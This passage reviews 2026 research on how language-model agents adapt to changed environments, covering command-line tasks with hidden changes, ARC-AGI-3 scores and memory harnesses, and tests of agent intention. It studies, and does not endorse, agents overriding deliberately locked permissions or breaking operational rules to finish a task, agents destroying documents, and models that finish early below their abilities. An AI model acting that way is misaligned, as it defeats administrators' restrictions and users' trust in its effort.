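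Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, directly compared undisclosed and disclosed changes. Seven models did tasks by typing commands into a computer. For each task, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to identify something that a successful solution relied on, then changed it. For example, a writable folder might become read-only. The task stayed the same and was still possible.

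On the first of three sets of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the models had to discover the change themselves. When the prompt described the change but not how to deal with it, they recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. The models could usually cope once they knew what had changed.

Models often noticed that something was wrong without adapting to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised a change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% and Grok in only 47.1%. Models that adapted poorly were more likely to retry commands that had already failed. Models with high success rates on the original tasks did not always adapt well. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9% to 74.7%).

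Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution and that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once, so these numbers don't measure how often everyday changes defeat an agent. This selection also gave GPT-5.5 an advantage. Each change was in place from the start of the task, so the models' expectations about folders and commands came from training, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested had learned the old rule earlier in the same episode.

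A useful additional condition would be a prompt that describes a change nobody has made. A model that relied entirely on the prompt would try to work around a problem that didn't exist. How soon a model returned to its normal behavior would show how much weight it gave to the results of its own actions.

Training can make a model better at discovering changes. Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on unchanged tasks raised its success on those tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but its success on changed tasks rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the training tasks contained a change, success on changed tasks reached 27.6%, and success on unchanged tasks stayed about the same. Varied training also produced better learners among the networks that trained with both normal and reversed controls.

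A tool's interface can change while its mechanism stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studied tools whose inputs had new names but whose functions were the same. Models made mistakes when calling these tools, and an extra program corrected many of their requests without retraining. A model that fails after such a change may know what the tool does but write the request in the wrong form.

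### Games without instructions

In the studies above, the models had expectations that turned out to be wrong. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, instead tests whether a model can discover how an unfamiliar world works. Each game appears as a grid of coloured squares, and the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. Later levels combine the game's mechanisms in harder ways. The games test in-context learning, but their rules don't normally change in ways that contradict what the player has learned.

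As *Schema* (2026) explains, the score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people need when they first play. The score for each level is the human number divided by the model's number, then squared, up to a cap. A model that takes 40 actions where people take 20 therefore earns a quarter of the points. Later levels count for more.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% in July. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several smaller models were still below 6%, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

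The models improved, but so did their access to their own past. In July, OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and received a condensed record when a game grew long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reported that the score tripled. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that went further, with a stored memory and a model of each game written as computer code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar comparison for a later model:

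| Model | What it could use from earlier in the game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | What ARC Prize's own test carried forward | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stored memories and a coded model of the game | 85.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes that it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when necessary | 99.9% |

The first two scores are from the 25 public games and the other two are from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so only scores for the same model are comparable. GPT-6 Astra used a higher reasoning effort for its lower score, so extra thinking did not make up for poorer memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on a harness that preserves the model's reasoning. A test that deletes most of the record after each move measures the effects of poor memory as well as the model's ability.

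Poor vision may explain some of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five without being given the rules, although it scored only 0.4% on the official benchmark. The gap could also have other causes, because the text versions did not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly and finishing a level is easier than finishing it in few moves.

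The high scores also extend to new games. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played in games written for the study. Agents running on the same model had written those games and no person had played them, so they may have been unusually easy for Claude, but it could not have memorised them from the public set.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

A model could master every game without showing what it is trying to bring about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for this by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the model still works toward it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends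 to get the money but not to destroy the car.

On this definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it if that action also guaranteed the outcome. When several outcomes together are the agent's reason for acting, we have to guarantee all of them, leaving out any that make no difference. To apply this to a system whose beliefs and desires we can't inspect, the researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes its policy.

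Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing a sentence in the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical help.

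In another conversation, the prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user mentioned an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then returned to "banana". This resembles a higher control loop that sets a temporary reference value for a lower one.

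These are single conversations with an old model, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way. The researchers also counted any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy. By that standard, a thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it turns its heater down when someone else supplies the heat. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition can cover a very wide range of systems, and think it is most appropriate for those that behave like rational agents.

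Telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may also affect it in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm above being helpful. We could check by naming C-4 in the prompt without saying what the user knows; if GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be the reason.

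### Whose goal does the adaptation serve?

A goal in a prompt is like a thermostat setting, because someone outside the system sets the reference value. A new prompt can make the same model build a tower or steer a conversation toward bananas. By Powers's distinction, the language model is therefore an artificial control system rather than something like an organism.

A prompt may leave much of the goal unspecified. The prompt for ARC-AGI-3 told models, "Your goal is to win", but they had to work out what winning meant in each game. A model that decides to collect a key so that it can open a door has set a goal that the prompt didn't mention. But that goal serves the one in the prompt, and the model would have no use for the key if the door were already open.

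To find a goal that does not come from the prompt, we can vary the prompt and look for an outcome that the model maintains each time. Finishing quickly is a possible example from the block experiments. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would compete with the instruction to measure carefully. Encouraging the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. A tendency to finish early might therefore persist across prompts. If this tendency is a goal, the model should also counteract disturbances that prolong its work, whereas a habit of measuring once would not make it do so.

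*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that coped well when the researchers rearranged its environment without making the task harder. But the agent was also sensitive to irrelevant features of the task that resembled goals. An evaluator who saw it move toward one of these features could wrongly conclude that reaching the feature was the agent's goal.

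It can be just as hard to tell whether an agent is following an instruction or serving the purpose behind it. Suppose a user asks the backup agent to run the copy command every evening. As long as the command works normally, an agent that follows the instruction literally will do the same thing as one that serves the user's purpose. If we swap the source and destination, the first agent will destroy the documents, while the second will stop or use another command.

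Adapting can also go against what the user wants. Singh and colleagues count an agent as successful if it restores permission to write to a read-only folder and then finishes the task. That is sensible if the folder became read-only by mistake, but if an administrator locked it on purpose, the agent would be overriding a restriction. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may finish a task through harmful actions or by breaking operational rules, so a success rate alone doesn't show whose interests the adaptation served.

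### Notes, memories and new weights

Stored notes let a model carry what it learned in one episode into the next, which the paddle network could do only through training. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a system that keeps rules about how its world works. In one test, it played 40 short games in which it had to choose the right key for a locked door. After the twentieth game, a different key opened the door. When the old key failed, the system discarded its rule, ran new experiments and found a replacement. It solved 69.6% of the games, compared with 1.3% for a version whose model of the world could not change.

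This system revises its policy between games, which counts as adaptation within an episode if all 40 games form one episode, or as adaptation between episodes, like training, if each game is its own episode. The system still solved 80.8% of the games when the researchers exchanged the names of the colours and rooms, so the result depended on what the keys did rather than what they were called.

In the harness that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 85.1%, agents that won a game deliberately consulted their memories an average of 1.63 times per decision, and agents that did so more often tended to complete more levels. The memories may have helped them win, or agents that were already doing well may have had more worth remembering.

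Old notes can also cause the failures they are supposed to prevent. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points out that researchers have not tested how agents adapt to a changed tool when their stored memories still describe the old one. An evaluator could test the same model on the same changed copy command, either with no notes or with notes from before the change. If the model kept overwriting the documents only when it had the old notes, the notes would be the cause, and deleting them might fix the problem without retraining.

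The phrase "test-time adaptation" covers both systems that change their weights during use and models with frozen weights that learn from their context. In CoinRun, the ACE algorithm kept training a network during the test levels. A language model could likewise receive a small weight update after each task, based on what had just happened. The agents that Kwon and colleagues discuss instead improve by accumulating experience in their context.

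Suppose the backup agent destroys some documents on Monday, and an overnight update changes its weights so that it uses the swapped command correctly on Tuesday. Monday's frozen model failed to adapt, but the model and its update process together succeeded. We could test whether the notes from Monday evening would have been enough without the update by restoring Monday's weights and keeping those notes.
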